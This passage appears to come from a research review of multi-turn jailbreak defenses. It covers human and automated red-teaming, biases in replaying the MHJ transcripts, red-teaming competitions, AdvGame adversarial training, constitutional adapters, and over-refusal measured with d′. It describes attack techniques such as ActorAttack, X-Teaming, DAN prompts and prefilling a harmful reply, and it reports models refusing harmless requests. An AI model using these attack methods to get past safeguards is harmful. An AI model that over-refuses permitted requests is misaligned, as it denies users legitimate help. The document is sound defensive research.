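Automated attackers have also improved since 2024. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) cites work by Kritz and colleagues in which the most capable language-model attackers performed on par with experienced human red-teamers. It also notes that people often miss unnatural-looking inputs that automated searches find. The 65-point gap from 2024 is therefore a poor guide to today's gap.

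### Replaying a transcript and facing a person

Later papers test defenses against "human" attacks using MHJ, the set of successful conversations from this study, but they only replay its fixed user messages. The dataset contains 2,912 of these messages without the original models' replies, so the model under test writes its own replies between them.

Suppose someone got a detective novel chatbot to reveal the murderer in six messages, and a tester now sends the same messages to a newer chatbot. Two features of this test make the attack look stronger or weaker than a real reader's would be.

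The MHJ dataset includes only conversations in which the attack worked, so a replayed conversation is a stronger attack than a person's average attempt. This raises the measured success rate. But the attack worked on a different chatbot and may exploit a weakness that the new one doesn't have, which lowers the rate. This second effect can be large. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B with no added defense gave a harmful final answer in 62% of MHJ conversations. All the conversations tested had succeeded live against a defended version of its close relative, Llama-3-8B. Over a third of the attacks therefore failed on a target that should have been easier, though differences in judging may account for some of the loss.

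Replaying a transcript also understates what a live attacker could achieve, because the recorded turns don't change when the model refuses. This bias probably grows with training, because a model that refuses more often gives a live attacker more chances to change approach and succeed where the transcript fails.

An invented example shows how much this could distort a before-and-after comparison. Suppose replayed conversations succeed on 60 of 100 goals before training and 30 after, so training seems to halve the success rate. Suppose also that a live person could turn half of the failed conversations into successes. The totals would then be 80 before training and 65 after, a relative fall of only 19%.

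Some evidence suggests that interaction matters this much for automated attackers. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) compared methods that interact with the target model during the attack to methods that rely only on prior knowledge. The interactive methods succeeded 45%, 19% and 77% of the time on average across three tasks, while the others mostly succeeded less than 5% of the time. The methods also differ in other ways, and the interactive ones needed many more queries, so these figures support the direction of the bias, but they are weak evidence of its size for MHJ.

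A tester could try to keep the conversation coherent by also replaying the first model's replies. The later messages would then make sense, but the new model would see itself giving help that it might never have given, which would tend to raise the success rate. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), which builds reusable tests from successful attacks, raises the question of what happens when one model's replies are transferred to another. Nobody outside the original project can replay the replies from MHJ, because the public dataset omits them.

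Li and colleagues also removed many conversations on the most dangerous subjects, such as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, from the dataset. The rates in the 2024 study imply 685 successes on HarmBench goals, but only 537 conversations were released, so at least 148 successes are missing. It's hard to say whether this raises or lowers the score, because a trained model might refuse those subjects more readily than the rest, or a person might have found a particularly good way around its refusals.

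These biases push a single model's MHJ score in different directions, so it could be too high or too low. When comparing scores before and after training, the main worry is that the MHJ messages don't react to the model's replies, which makes the training look better than it is. Ma and colleagues measured real improvements against those messages, but the improvement against a live person would probably be smaller.

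### Live human tests in 2025

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition, held from March 8 to April 6, 2025, in which people attacked 22 leading models running as AI agents with simulated tools. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several large developers sponsored it. Competitors did not know which model they faced, and they could chat with an agent directly or hide instructions in the material it read. According to Gray Swan, which hosted the competition, people broke every model many times on every type of harmful behavior. Anthropic's Claude models were the most robust, but the models differ in size, training data and much else, so the ranking can't show what any one kind of training achieved.

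Layered defenses did stop most people in a smaller contest that September. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on 217 active players who worked on 11 challenges over ten days. About 98% completed the introductory task, while about 34% solved the last one, which had several layers of defense. Some of the others may have run out of time or interest. The result fairly shows both what defenses can do against people of mixed skill and where they fall short, since roughly 70 players still got through.

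Tests by AISI's own experts are the clearest sign that defenses can slow a skilled attacker. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long the experts took to find a universal jailbreak in two systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, in this case about biological misuse. They broke the first system in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took them over seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required a new attack. They still found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. AISI also says that its biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities.

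The factor of 40 compares two different systems, so it doesn't measure how much safety training alone increases the effort an adaptive attacker needs. AISI credits the progress to a combination of safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks. It reports much less progress on open-weight models, where users can switch off the monitoring. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of monitoring from that of safety training either, because anyone who downloads an open model can also cheaply train away its refusals.

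Developers use human red-teaming to improve training as well as to measure it. Amazon (2025) describes a process for its Nova models in which people find prompts that might draw out unsafe replies, and an automated system then generates more attacks from them, including multi-turn ones. Amazon uses the results to find and correct weaknesses. Such a process could make a model safer without showing how much any one round of fine-tuning contributed.

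### Trained defenders against live attackers

The Amazon Nova AI Challenge addressed multi-turn training more directly, although its scored matches used automated attackers. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) describes three tournaments between ten university teams. Five teams defended versions of the same 8-billion-parameter coding model, and five built systems to attack them. In each tournament, every attacker-defender pair held 200 live conversations, and the attacker could send up to five messages in each.

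An attack could succeed in two ways. If a defender wrote code with a security flaw, a program detected it automatically. If it found no such flaw, three human cybersecurity experts decided whether the defender had helped with a cyberattack. Only the second kind resembles a jailbreak, since a user can get insecure code with an innocent request. The organizers' leaderboards give these rates across all 5,000 conversations in each tournament:

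| Result | Tournament 1 | Tournament 2 | Tournament 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 19.3% | 27.6% | 20.8% |
| Help with a cyberattack | 11.7% | 4.7% | 3.6% |

Help with cyberattacks fell by about 70% even as the attackers improved. In the third tournament, one of the two highest-ranked defenders gave such help in 3 of 1,000 conversations, and the other in 4 of 1,000. These are good results against live multi-turn attacks, and the defenders lost little usefulness on the organizers' tests.

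Part of the fall, though, comes from how the contest worked. Attackers turned increasingly to insecure code because it was easier to get, so they made fewer serious attempts to get help with cyberattacks. The human experts also never checked conversations in which the program had already found a flaw. The published counts don't include the number of conversations that aimed at a cyberattack, so we can't calculate a proper success rate for jailbreaks.

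Defenders could also train on the attacks from earlier tournaments. Sahai and colleagues think this explains why the rankings changed so much, because a successful attacker gave the defenders more examples to learn from. They say the defenders became resistant to attacks similar to those they had already seen. Consistent with this, *RedTWIZ* (2025) reports that its team's score fell from 27.83% in the first tournament to 12.29% in the third, even though the team had added new strategies and a planner. It attributes part of the decline to stronger defenders.

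From the second tournament on, attackers also got 200 unscored conversations with each defender to look for weaknesses. Their systems could adapt automatically, but the teams could not retrain them or change them by hand before the scored match. The contest is therefore a harder test than replaying fixed attacks, but an easier one than facing a person who can study failures and redesign the attack.

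In the finals, eight expert judges worked in pairs to attack the defenders by hand. Their impressions helped decide the winner, but the organizers' account gives no success rate for these sessions. NWQuantum's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge returns with Nova Forge access for competing teams* says the 2026 contest centers on agents that carry out multi-step software tasks.

### Separating fine-tuning from filters

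The fine-tuned model was only one part of each Nova defender. Teams could also add rules and small models to screen inputs and outputs. Czech Technical University's team used a classifier to detect a user's intent and change the model's instructions accordingly. Columbia's team added a guard that checked each draft answer. Virginia Tech's team relied mostly on fine-tuning, with data that included its own failures from the tournaments. The leaderboards are anonymous, so we can't see how well this worked.

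The University of Illinois's PurpCorn-PLAN won the defenders' competition, according to the ACTION Institute, which had two researchers on the team. The team trained its model to reason about safety and added only light, rule-based checks. Its win suggests that a defense can rely mainly on training and still beat rivals with more elaborate screening, though the judges also weighed how useful the systems were. The team's paper, *PurpCode* (2025), lists multi-turn prompts among the attacks the team prepared for its own red-teaming, but the win doesn't show how much those prompts helped.

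A system's overall score can't separate the effect of safety training from the effect of a filter. Suppose attacks succeed 80% of the time on an unprotected model. Training halves that to 40%, and a filter then catches three quarters of the remaining attacks, leaving 10%. Weaker training with a better filter could easily produce the same 10%. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to test the model with neither protection, with each one alone, and with both. These tests would also show whether training and the filter stop the same attacks. If they do, adding the filter to a trained model helps less than its results on an untrained model would suggest.

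CYGNET's public chat page ended a conversation as soon as it detected harmful content, but the version Li and colleagues tested in the 2024 study let red-teamers continue. They broke 70.4% of goals before the point of detection and another 7.1% after it. Those 17 extra goals measure how much protection came from closing the conversation rather than from the model's earlier behavior.

### A blind trial with the same attackers

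A direct test would have the same people attack a model before and after multi-turn fine-tuning, with all filters off and without knowing which version they were facing. It could use the 240 HarmBench goals from the 2024 study. Two different people would attempt each goal, one on each version, because someone who has already found a way through will remember it. Every person would attack both versions in random order, so that practice would help attacks on both equally.

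Hiding the model's name would not be enough to keep people from knowing which version they are attacking, because constant refusals would reveal it. People might also try less hard once they think they have the difficult version. The researchers could ask everyone at the end to guess which version they attacked, then check whether the results differ between people who guessed right and those who didn't.

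The budget and scoring would also have to match, as they do in *MT-JailBench* (2026), a framework for comparing automated multi-turn attacks. In this trial, each red-teamer would get 30 minutes, and reviewers would score the answers without knowing which version of the model produced them. Recording the time to each success would show whether the training had made successful attacks take longer.

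With 240 goals per version, a fall from 80% to 65% would have a margin of error of about eight points either way, and somewhat more because each person would attack many goals. At 30 minutes per attempt, the attacks would take at most 240 hours, the same time Li and colleagues' red-teamers spent on a separate experiment with a single model trained to forget hazardous biology. Adding a third version as a control, trained on single-message refusals, would take at most another 120 hours.

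The researchers should also replay MHJ and run an automated multi-turn attack on every version. If the replays' success rate falls by half while human red-teamers do nearly as well as before, developers would know to stop treating MHJ scores as a substitute for human testing. If success rates fall by similar amounts for all three, developers could use replays and automated attacks with more confidence, at least for models and training of this kind.

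## Which features of training make a defense carry over

A model trained on SafeMTData resisted ActorAttack but not X-Teaming, while models trained on five families of attack resisted several attacks from outside their training data. Rahman and colleagues think the first model failed against X-Teaming because its dataset was too narrow, in which case more varied data would fix the problem. Nasr and colleagues expect any fixed set of attacks to leave gaps, which suggests that the attacker should keep learning during training. Ma and colleagues think the problem is what developers train the model to write. Other researchers change the model's internal representations. Some evidence supports each of these remedies, but most experiments changed several things at once.

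### Variety of attacks

The argument for training on varied attacks is that shortcuts stop working. If the attacks involve theater directors, book reviewers and worried friends as well as butlers, the chatbot can't learn to stop them all just by treating butlers as a warning sign.

Rahman and colleagues measured variety with embeddings. An embedding model, here MiniLMv2, turns a piece of text into a list of numbers that represents a direction in space, and texts with similar meanings get similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are identical and near 0 if the texts have little in common. The diversity score is evidently one minus this similarity, averaged over pairs:

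diversity = average of (1 − cos(*eᵢ*, *eⱼ*)) over all pairs of plans *i* and *j* for the same goal

The researchers compared ten random plans for each harmful goal, or 45 pairs per goal. The average similarity between two plans was about 0.30 for X-Teaming and 0.72 for ActorAttack. Each method's score is one minus this average, which gives 0.702 for X-Teaming and 0.278 for ActorAttack.

These scores compare different kinds of text. The researchers embedded a persona, a context and an approach for X-Teaming, but a person or thing and its relationship to the goal for ActorAttack. ActorAttack's pairs for one goal all describe links to the same subject, so they will tend to be similar. X-Teaming's plans include occupations and settings that can differ widely even when the conversations end with the same question. In the detective novel example, a plan with a theater director and one with a librarian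 would have quite different embeddings, though both characters ask who the murderer is.

Rahman and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, using the attack messages themselves. Based on three successful messages for each of 40 goals, X-Teaming scored 0.466 for variety and ActorAttack scored 0.288, which cuts X-Teaming's lead from 153% to 62%. Even this score only measures variety within a goal, not how many different tactics a dataset contains or whether a model would need different knowledge to resist them.

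The part of XGuard-Train used for training was also about eight times larger than SafeMTData and covered more goals, so we can't conclude from its results that variety was the cause. Rahman and colleagues made three passes over each dataset and mixed in ordinary instruction data at the same ratio, so the XGuard models probably also had about eight times as much training. XGuard-Train's conversations came from attacks on three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3), which gave the trained model a wider range of earlier replies to learn from.

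Extra SafeMTData conversations barely helped against ActorAttack. More data from one generator might still help against an unfamiliar attack if it covers additional harmful goals.

The variety of personas in XGuard-Train also didn't consistently help against single-message attacks. Rahman and colleagues tested the models on Jailbreak Trigger, a set of 13 kinds of attack. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the rate of harmful replies was 5.5% after XGuard-Train and 8.75% after either SafeMTData or no safety data. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 18.0% after XGuard-Train and 10.0% in the other two cases.

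Ma and colleagues' five families are the other main evidence for variety, but they have the same gap, because no model was trained on just one family. Variety plausibly helps a defense carry over, which fits SafeMTData's failure against X-Teaming, but nobody has yet tested this with the amount of data held fixed.

### What the model learns to write

Ma and colleagues used several methods to train models on the same conversations. The average safe rates on Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 60.6% to 92.9%, compared with 59.9% before training. The lowest rate came from SDGO, which rewards a model according to its own judgment of whether a reply is harmful. A varied dataset evidently isn't enough if the training method makes poor use of it.

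Their explanation starts from shallow alignment, the name for safety training's concentration on the first few tokens of a reply. Researchers detect it by comparing the model before and after safety training. At each position in a text, both models assign a probability to every possible next token, and the gap between the two sets of probabilities is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*v*) × log(*P*(*v*) / *Q*(*v*)), summed over every possible next token *v*

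The divergence is zero where the models' predictions are identical. In a shallowly aligned model, it is large at the start of the reply, where the first words signal refusal ("I can't") or compliance ("Certainly"), and small afterward.

Others have tried to make alignment deeper, for instance by training models to recover after a harmful opening. Ma and colleagues instead put the line about the user's intent and the written decision before the reply, at the point where its direction is set.

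They tested the design by removing or changing one part at a time on Llama.

- Without the decision line, safety fell on every test set. On MHJ, the human-written conversations, the safe rate dropped below that of the untrained model.
- Without the line about intent, the model lost much less safety but refused more harmless requests.
- With the reward spread over every turn instead of the last one, the model became less safe and refused the fewest harmless requests.
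- When only the text up to the decision was trained, and not the reply, the model stayed robust but refused somewhat more harmless requests.

In the first result, a model that wrote about the user's intent but never committed to a decision did not benefit from the training on MHJ, even though the training conversations and the reward were the same.

However, the drop below the untrained model was probably less serious than it sounds, and the model without a decision line may have stayed near where it started. Ma and colleagues show the ablation only as bars in a chart, without exact figures. They scored the untrained model on 300 of the 537 MHJ conversations, so its 38.0% safe rate has a margin of error of more than five points. The prompt for the judge-rewarded version had also lowered the safe rate to 35.0% before any training.

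Plain supervised fine-tuning on the same data raised Llama's MHJ safe rate to 55.1% without a decision line, which is stronger evidence against the idea that a defense needs an explicit decision. The ablation therefore shows that the decision matters within this method, which uses reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that models trained on ordinary refusals can't resist new attacks.

The decision line might also help by making reinforcement learning easier. The model learns from differences in reward among 16 attempts at the same conversation, so it learns nothing if all 16 get the same reward. If a model has a 5% chance of refusing on each attempt, all 16 will fail to refuse 44% of the time. If asking for a decision raises that chance to 20%, this happens only 3% of the time. The line would then be useful mainly because it produces refusals that training can reward.

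#### Forcing the decision

In 104 held-out conversations, Ma and colleagues also replaced what the model wrote before its reply with a stock text. This text ended in a decision they chose, and the model then wrote only the reply.

Forcing "refuse" made even the untrained models perfectly safe, so a model doesn't need special training to follow a decision it has already written down. Forcing "comply" made the untrained models' safety collapse, but the trained models stayed much safer. On Llama, the rule-rewarded model was almost as safe with a forced "comply" as when it made its own decision, so the training changed how the model replies as well as which label it picks.

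A harsher test forced "refuse" and then also supplied the first few tokens of a harmful reply. The untrained models lost most of their safety within a handful of tokens. The trained Llama models lost theirs gradually, but the trained Qwen3 models did little better than untrained ones once the harmful opening got longer. This attack requires writing the beginning of the model's reply, which someone running a downloaded model can do but an ordinary chatbot user can't.

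These experiments are good evidence that the decision controls the reply, but weaker evidence about new attacks, because all 104 conversations came from SEMA, one of the five families used in training. If an unfamiliar attack gets the model to write "comply", the reply will follow that decision just as reliably. A test of transfer would have to show that the decision stays correct, for instance by reporting how often the model wrote "refuse" on MHJ and what happened when it didn't.

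Ma and colleagues report that the changes from training, measured by KL divergence, build up before the decision, peak near it and then fade. But they measured the divergence on replies written by the original model, which contain no decision line. The peak therefore falls on ordinary reply text, at about the position where the trained model would usually write its decision.

#### Settings and objectives

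Different amounts of tuning may explain some of the gap between methods. Ma and colleagues retuned four of the existing methods for Qwen3-8B. For standard preference training, they raised the learning rate and trained for eight passes. On Llama, they kept the published settings because these already had some effect.

The results seem to reflect a difference in tuning. Standard preference training, MTSA and MUSE-D raised the average safe rate by 7 to 10 points on Llama and by 34 to 40 points on the retuned Qwen3. Qwen3 started lower, so it had more room to improve, but Llama also had 40 points of room. More aggressive settings might have narrowed the gap with the new method. A developer choosing between training objectives should devote equal effort to tuning each one on each base model before concluding that one transfers better.

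### An attacker that learns alongside the defender

Unlike a fixed dataset, an attacker that learns during training can respond when the defender finds a shortcut, because it is rewarded for attacks that still work and will write more like them. Paulus and colleagues built AdvGame on this principle. The attacker and defender both start as ordinary chatbots with no shared weights, and training repeats the following steps.

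1. The system picks a plain request, harmful or harmless, from a public dataset called WildJailbreak.
2. The attacker writes two new versions of it. A version that changes the meaning of the request automatically loses.
3. The defender writes two replies to each version.
4. A judge model picks the better reply in each pair. For a harmful request, that is the one that better steers the user toward safe information, and for a harmless request it is the more helpful one.
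5. The judge then compares the attacker's two versions by the replies they got. With a harmful request, the attacker wins by getting help. With a harmless request, it wins by making the defender hold back.
6. Both models update so that the winning texts become more probable relative to the losing ones, without moving too far from the original models.

In the detective novel example, the attacker would try to make "Who is the murderer?" sound innocent and "Who wrote this book?" sound suspicious. The defender loses when it refuses harmless requests, so it can't win by refusing everything.

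Step 5 differs from Self-RedTeam, an earlier method in which one model plays both attacker and defender, and the attacker's reward is the exact opposite of the defender's. Paulus and colleagues argue that opposite rewards make the attacker's job too easy, because it can win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which is neither safe nor helpful. They also think a model that can write good attacks is a poor choice for a safe defender.

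The update in step 6 uses a standard formula for learning from preferences. For a prompt *x*, a winning reply *w* and a losing reply *l*, the defender's loss is

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(*w*|*x*) / π₀(*w*|*x*)) − log(π(*l*|*x*) / π₀(*l*|*x*))])

where π is the current model, π₀ is the original model, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β (0.1 here) controls how far the model may drift. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the winner more than that of the loser. The attacker has the same kind of loss for its two versions of the request. To keep training stable, the texts in steps 2 and 3 come from running averages of the two models' recent weights.

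#### Attacks from outside the loop

Paulus and colleagues tested the defenders on HarmBench goals with three attacks not used in training: PAIR, GCG and TAP, a variant of PAIR that explores several branches at once. The table gives attack success rates for these and for the familiar attack, AdvGame's own attacker, which had ten tries at each goal.

| Base model | Attack | Before training | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | AdvGame's transfer ratio |
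|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | AdvGame's attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% | – |
| | PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% | 1.05 |
| | TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% | 1.00 |
| | GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvGame's attacker | 34.4% | 15.9% | 9.7% | – |
| | PAIR | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% | 1.09 |
| | TAP | 49.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 1.03 |
| | GCG | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 0.60 |

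AdvGame's protection carried over fully to PAIR and TAP, which reword requests in natural language as its training attacker does. It carried over less well to GCG, which works differently. The protection transferred much better than SafeMTData's did against X-Teaming, but PAIR and TAP are also more similar to the attack used in training. All of the attacks in the table send the defender single messages, so the results don't show whether the same training would help against attacks spread over a conversation.

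Self-RedTeam also trained with a learning attacker, yet on Qwen it barely slowed PAIR and TAP. Letting the attacker learn is therefore not enough by itself. (Paulus and colleagues built the competing method and ran these tests, though they used the Self-RedTeam developers' own trained model for Qwen.)

#### How much the learning matters

One of Paulus and colleagues' ablations suggests that most of AdvGame's success doesn't come from the attacker improving during training. They trained a version whose attacker learned to produce text in the right format but not to attack better. The next table compares this version with the full method and two other variants on Qwen. The percentages are success rates for prewritten attacks, including "Do Anything Now" (DAN) prompts collected from the internet.

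| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker doesn't improve | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores replies one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

A defender trained against an attacker that never improved still got 82% to 99% of the full reduction. Averaging the weights and having the judge compare two replies mattered more than having a better attacker. Scores were worse without attacker training, which Paulus and colleagues conclude is important, but the difference is modest compared with the others in the table.

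The attacker that didn't improve still wrote fresh versions of each request throughout training, and the defender still learned from its own latest replies, which is quite different from training on a fixed set like SafeMTData. No version trained on a set of prewritten attacks, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from fresh ones. The tests also used prewritten attacks, and a defender trained against a stronger attacker might have a bigger advantage against a live attacker.

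Some of the protection on Llama came with more refusals. The share of harmless WildJailbreak requests that Llama answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, though its score on another set of harmless requests rose slightly. Qwen's share fell only from 100.0% to 94.4%, so extra caution explains less of its improvement.

This method would be harder to apply to conversations than to single requests. The attacker would have to plan several messages ahead, and training would require identifying which message made an attack succeed. Ma and colleagues' scripted attackers avoid this difficulty, but they don't learn.

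### Changing the model's internal representations

A model might fail to refuse a disguised request because it represents the request internally as harmless. If its representation of a harmful request disguised as a theater director's question is close to that of an ordinary question about casting, what it learned to do with harmful requests may not affect its response. Training on more refusals would help only if it happened to change the representation of the new disguise too. Methods such as circuit breaking and X-Boundary try to change these representations directly.

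The results so far are mixed. Circuit breaking worked against ActorAttack without any multi-turn training data. X-Boundary, trained on Ma and colleagues' data, stopped nearly all the familiar attacks on Llama but did no better than plain fine-tuning on MHJ. Its success on the familiar attacks also depends on the judge. On the AdvBench conversations, GPT-5-mini marked 97.9% of the X-Boundary model's final replies as safe, but Qwen3Guard marked only 36.8% as safe. For the rule-rewarded model, the same judges marked 98.8% and 98.4% as safe. The disagreement over X-Boundary makes it hard to tell how well it protected the model even against familiar attacks.

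#### Constitutional adapters

*Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) reports that training without any attacks improved resistance to multi-turn attacks. Claude Opus 5 turned the principles in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave, into about 18,000 training documents. Some were chats in which an assistant gives advice in a difficult situation, and the others were stories about an AI character who acts on the principles.

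They then trained a small add-on, or adapter, to predict this text while keeping the original model frozen. One kind is a LoRA. Another, which they call a ReLU steer, adds a learned direction to the model's activations, more strongly for some tokens than others.

Training on synthetic documents can change a model's style and make it more compliant. To remove such side effects, they made a second set of documents in the same way from a handbook about careful work that said nothing about values. They trained another adapter on it and subtracted it from the first. For a LoRA, the final weights are

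*W*′ = *W* + α × (Δ*W* from the constitution − Δ*W* from the handbook)

where α sets the strength and can be changed while the model is in use.

On Qwen3.5-4B, the constitution adapters raised the rate of successful defense against Crescendo and ActorAttack by about 15 percentage points, and subtracting the handbook adapter raised the gain to about 30. A 27-billion-parameter model ran both attacks live. Instructions in the system prompt improved defense much less.

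Both attacks use a generator and tactics that are new to a defense trained this way. The training data contained no harmful requests or jailbreaks, and apparently no long conversations. Lowet and Kurzeja describe generating a prompt and a response for each advice chat, which suggests that each chat was a single exchange. If so, a model can become more resistant to multi-turn attacks without training on multi-turn data.

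They had first tried the more obvious approach, training adapters on refused harmful requests and successful jailbreaks, but the adapters generalized poorly to new jailbreaks. That fits the view that training on attacks teaches a model to recognize those attacks. But they give no detailed results for this attempt, so we can't tell whether better data would have made it work.

#### What the adapters changed

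The training behind these gains differed in its content, which consisted of examples of good judgment instead of attacks and refusals. Rahman and colleagues also used LoRA when they trained on SafeMTData. Working on representations does not fully explain the gains, because the LoRA adapters learned by ordinary text prediction and still balanced multi-turn defense and helpfulness better than the ReLU steers, which act on internal activity directly.

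Another doubt is that subtracting the handbook adapter should make the model refuse more in general, because that adapter made the model easier to jailbreak and less likely to refuse harmless requests. At normal strength, the combined adapters increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points.

A comparison with refusal steering suggests this isn't the whole explanation. Refusal steering finds the average difference between a model's internal activity on requests it refuses and on requests it answers, then adds that difference all the time. It increased refusals of harmless requests about as much as the combined adapters did, but the adapters were more than three times as effective against the multi-turn attacks. Lowet and Kurzeja found that the directions learned by the ReLU steers were at right angles to the simple refusal direction. The adapters therefore seem to have changed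 something other than a general readiness to refuse, though we can't tell what from the geometry.

Distance from the system prompt may partly explain which defenses carry over. When Lowet and Kurzeja put long passages from public-domain books between the system prompt and a single-message attack, the prompt became less protective and eventually did more harm than good. The adapters kept working because they act on every token. Instructions at the top of a long conversation may weaken in the same way. Ma and colleagues' models also use a system prompt to ask for a decision, so they are worth testing on conversations much longer than the seven turns used in training.

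The effects were smaller and less consistent on three other model families, and none of the models had more than 8 billion parameters. The adapters reduced performance on coding and tool use. Claude models wrote the training documents and graded the jailbreaks, though the researchers checked a sample by hand. They didn't test attacks optimized against the adapters. They also didn't compare the adapters with a model trained on SafeMTData or XGuard-Train, so we know that training on principles can help against multi-turn attacks, but not whether it helps more than training on attacks.

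### Testing variety, size and objective together

A factorial experiment, which tries every combination of several choices, could separate these explanations. It would vary three things.

- Variety: all the attacks come from one family, or equal numbers come from five.
- Size: the training set has 1,500 attack conversations or 12,000.
- Objective: the model learns plain refusals, refusals that follow a written decision, or changed representations in the style of X-Boundary.

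The researchers should train the written decision with supervised fine-tuning here, so that reinforcement learning can't explain a difference from plain refusals. Every training set would use the same 500 harmful goals, the same language model to write the messages and the same mix of harmless dialogues. Every model would train for the same number of steps, because otherwise the models with more data would also train for longer. The researchers would put equal effort into tuning each objective on the base model, using only familiar attacks.

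A model trained on one family might do well or badly because of which family it was, so a separate model should be trained on each of the five families for every combination of size and objective. Training another five models per combination on the mixed data, with different random seeds, would keep the comparison even. Two sizes and three objectives then give 60 models. Testing each on 200 goals with live X-Teaming, live ActorAttack and replayed MHJ conversations would take 36,000 attempts.

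The effect of variety is then

variety effect = (average relative fall in ASR with five families) − (average relative fall in ASR with one family)

with size and objective held fixed. The effects of size and objective have the same form. Suppose 1,500 conversations from five families cut X-Teaming's success by 40%, while 12,000 from one family cut it by 10%. Variety would clearly matter more than size, and developers could stop paying for ever larger sets from one generator. If the results were the other way around, XGuard-Train's advantage would look like an effect of its size.

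The choices may also interact. Variety in the training attacks might help a lot with plain refusals but hardly at all with a written decision, if writing about the user's intent already steers the model away from superficial cues. An experiment that changed only one choice at a time could miss this. The researchers should also calculate the diversity score for the attack messages in every training set, to check that five attack families are more varied than one.

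A second experiment could then use the best combination and vary the attacker. Three models would train on the same number of attacks, the first on attacks written in advance, the second on fresh attacks from an attacker that never improves, and the third on attacks from an attacker that learns. AdvGame's ablation compared only the last two, so including the first would show how much of the benefit comes from not reusing the same conversations.

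## Whether a lower attack rate means better recognition of harm

Researchers count an attack as stopped when the model's reply is safe, and a refusal is almost always safe. A model that refuses more of everything will therefore score better against every attack, including attacks missing from its training data. Apparent transfer to unseen attacks could come from a general shift toward refusal, even if the model is no better at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones.

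The detective novel chatbot could refuse every question about a character. This would stop both the theater director and the reader who asks about the butler, but the chatbot would also refuse a reader who wants to know how to pronounce the detective's surname.

### What the over-refusal tests contain

Ma and colleagues measured over-refusal with two sets of harmless requests, XSTest and XSB. On Llama-3.1-8B, their rule-rewarded training raised refusals from 10.0% to 20.4% on XSTest and from 30.0% to 54.4% on XSB. They accept this as a real drawback, since both increases are larger than sampling error can explain.

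*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions written by hand, each a single sentence that sounds dangerous but isn't. They cover ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, and violence inside a video game. It also contains 200 unsafe questions made by slightly editing the safe ones, such as changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". A model that has learned to react to the word "kill" will treat the two alike.

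*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extended this design in XSB, which has 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts in 12 types. A language model drafted the prompts and people corrected them. The new types include role play, moral dilemmas and harmless tasks involving alarming sentences, such as translating them.

Over-refusal rates depend heavily on how researchers score the replies. Yuan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B complied with 91.6% of XSB's safe prompts, so it refused at most 8.4%, while Ma and colleagues reported an over-refusal rate of 30.0% for the instruction-tuned version. Partial refusals may account for some of the gap. When Röttger and colleagues tested a Llama 2 model with its original system prompt, it fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%, so its over-refusal rate rises from 38% to about 60% if partial refusals count.

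### Separating recognition from willingness to refuse

Signal detection theory can separate the two explanations. Suppose a model gives every request a suspicion score and refuses those above a threshold. Harmful requests score higher on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. If the two groups' scores move further apart, the model can stop more attacks without blocking more harmless requests.

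The sensitivity index d′ measures the distance between the groups:

d′ = *z*(safe rate on harmful conversations) − *z*(over-refusal rate)

The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, d′ stays the same wherever the threshold is.

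d′ can be calculated from the percentages Ma and colleagues report, although they don't report d′ itself. Before training, Llama responded safely to 38.0% of the human-written MHJ conversations and refused 30.0% of XSB, so d′ is −0.31 − (−0.52), or about 0.22. The table shows the same calculation for other models and for XSTest.

| Base model | Training | MHJ safe rate | XSB refusals | XSTest refusals | d′, MHJ and XSB | d′, MHJ and XSTest |
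|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 38.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| | Plain fine-tuning | 55.1% | 45.6% | 14.0% | 0.24 | 1.21 |
| | Rule-rewarded | 58.5% | 54.4% | 20.4% | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| | Judge-rewarded | 71.1% | 50.0% | 21.6% | 0.56 | 1.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 22.3% | 15.6% | 7.2% | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| | Plain fine-tuning | 35.6% | 40.9% | 17.6% | −0.14 | 0.56 |
| | Rule-rewarded | 75.2% | 56.8% | 26.4% | 0.51 | 1.31 |
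| | Judge-rewarded | 63.1% | 42.6% | 16.8% | 0.52 | 1.30 |

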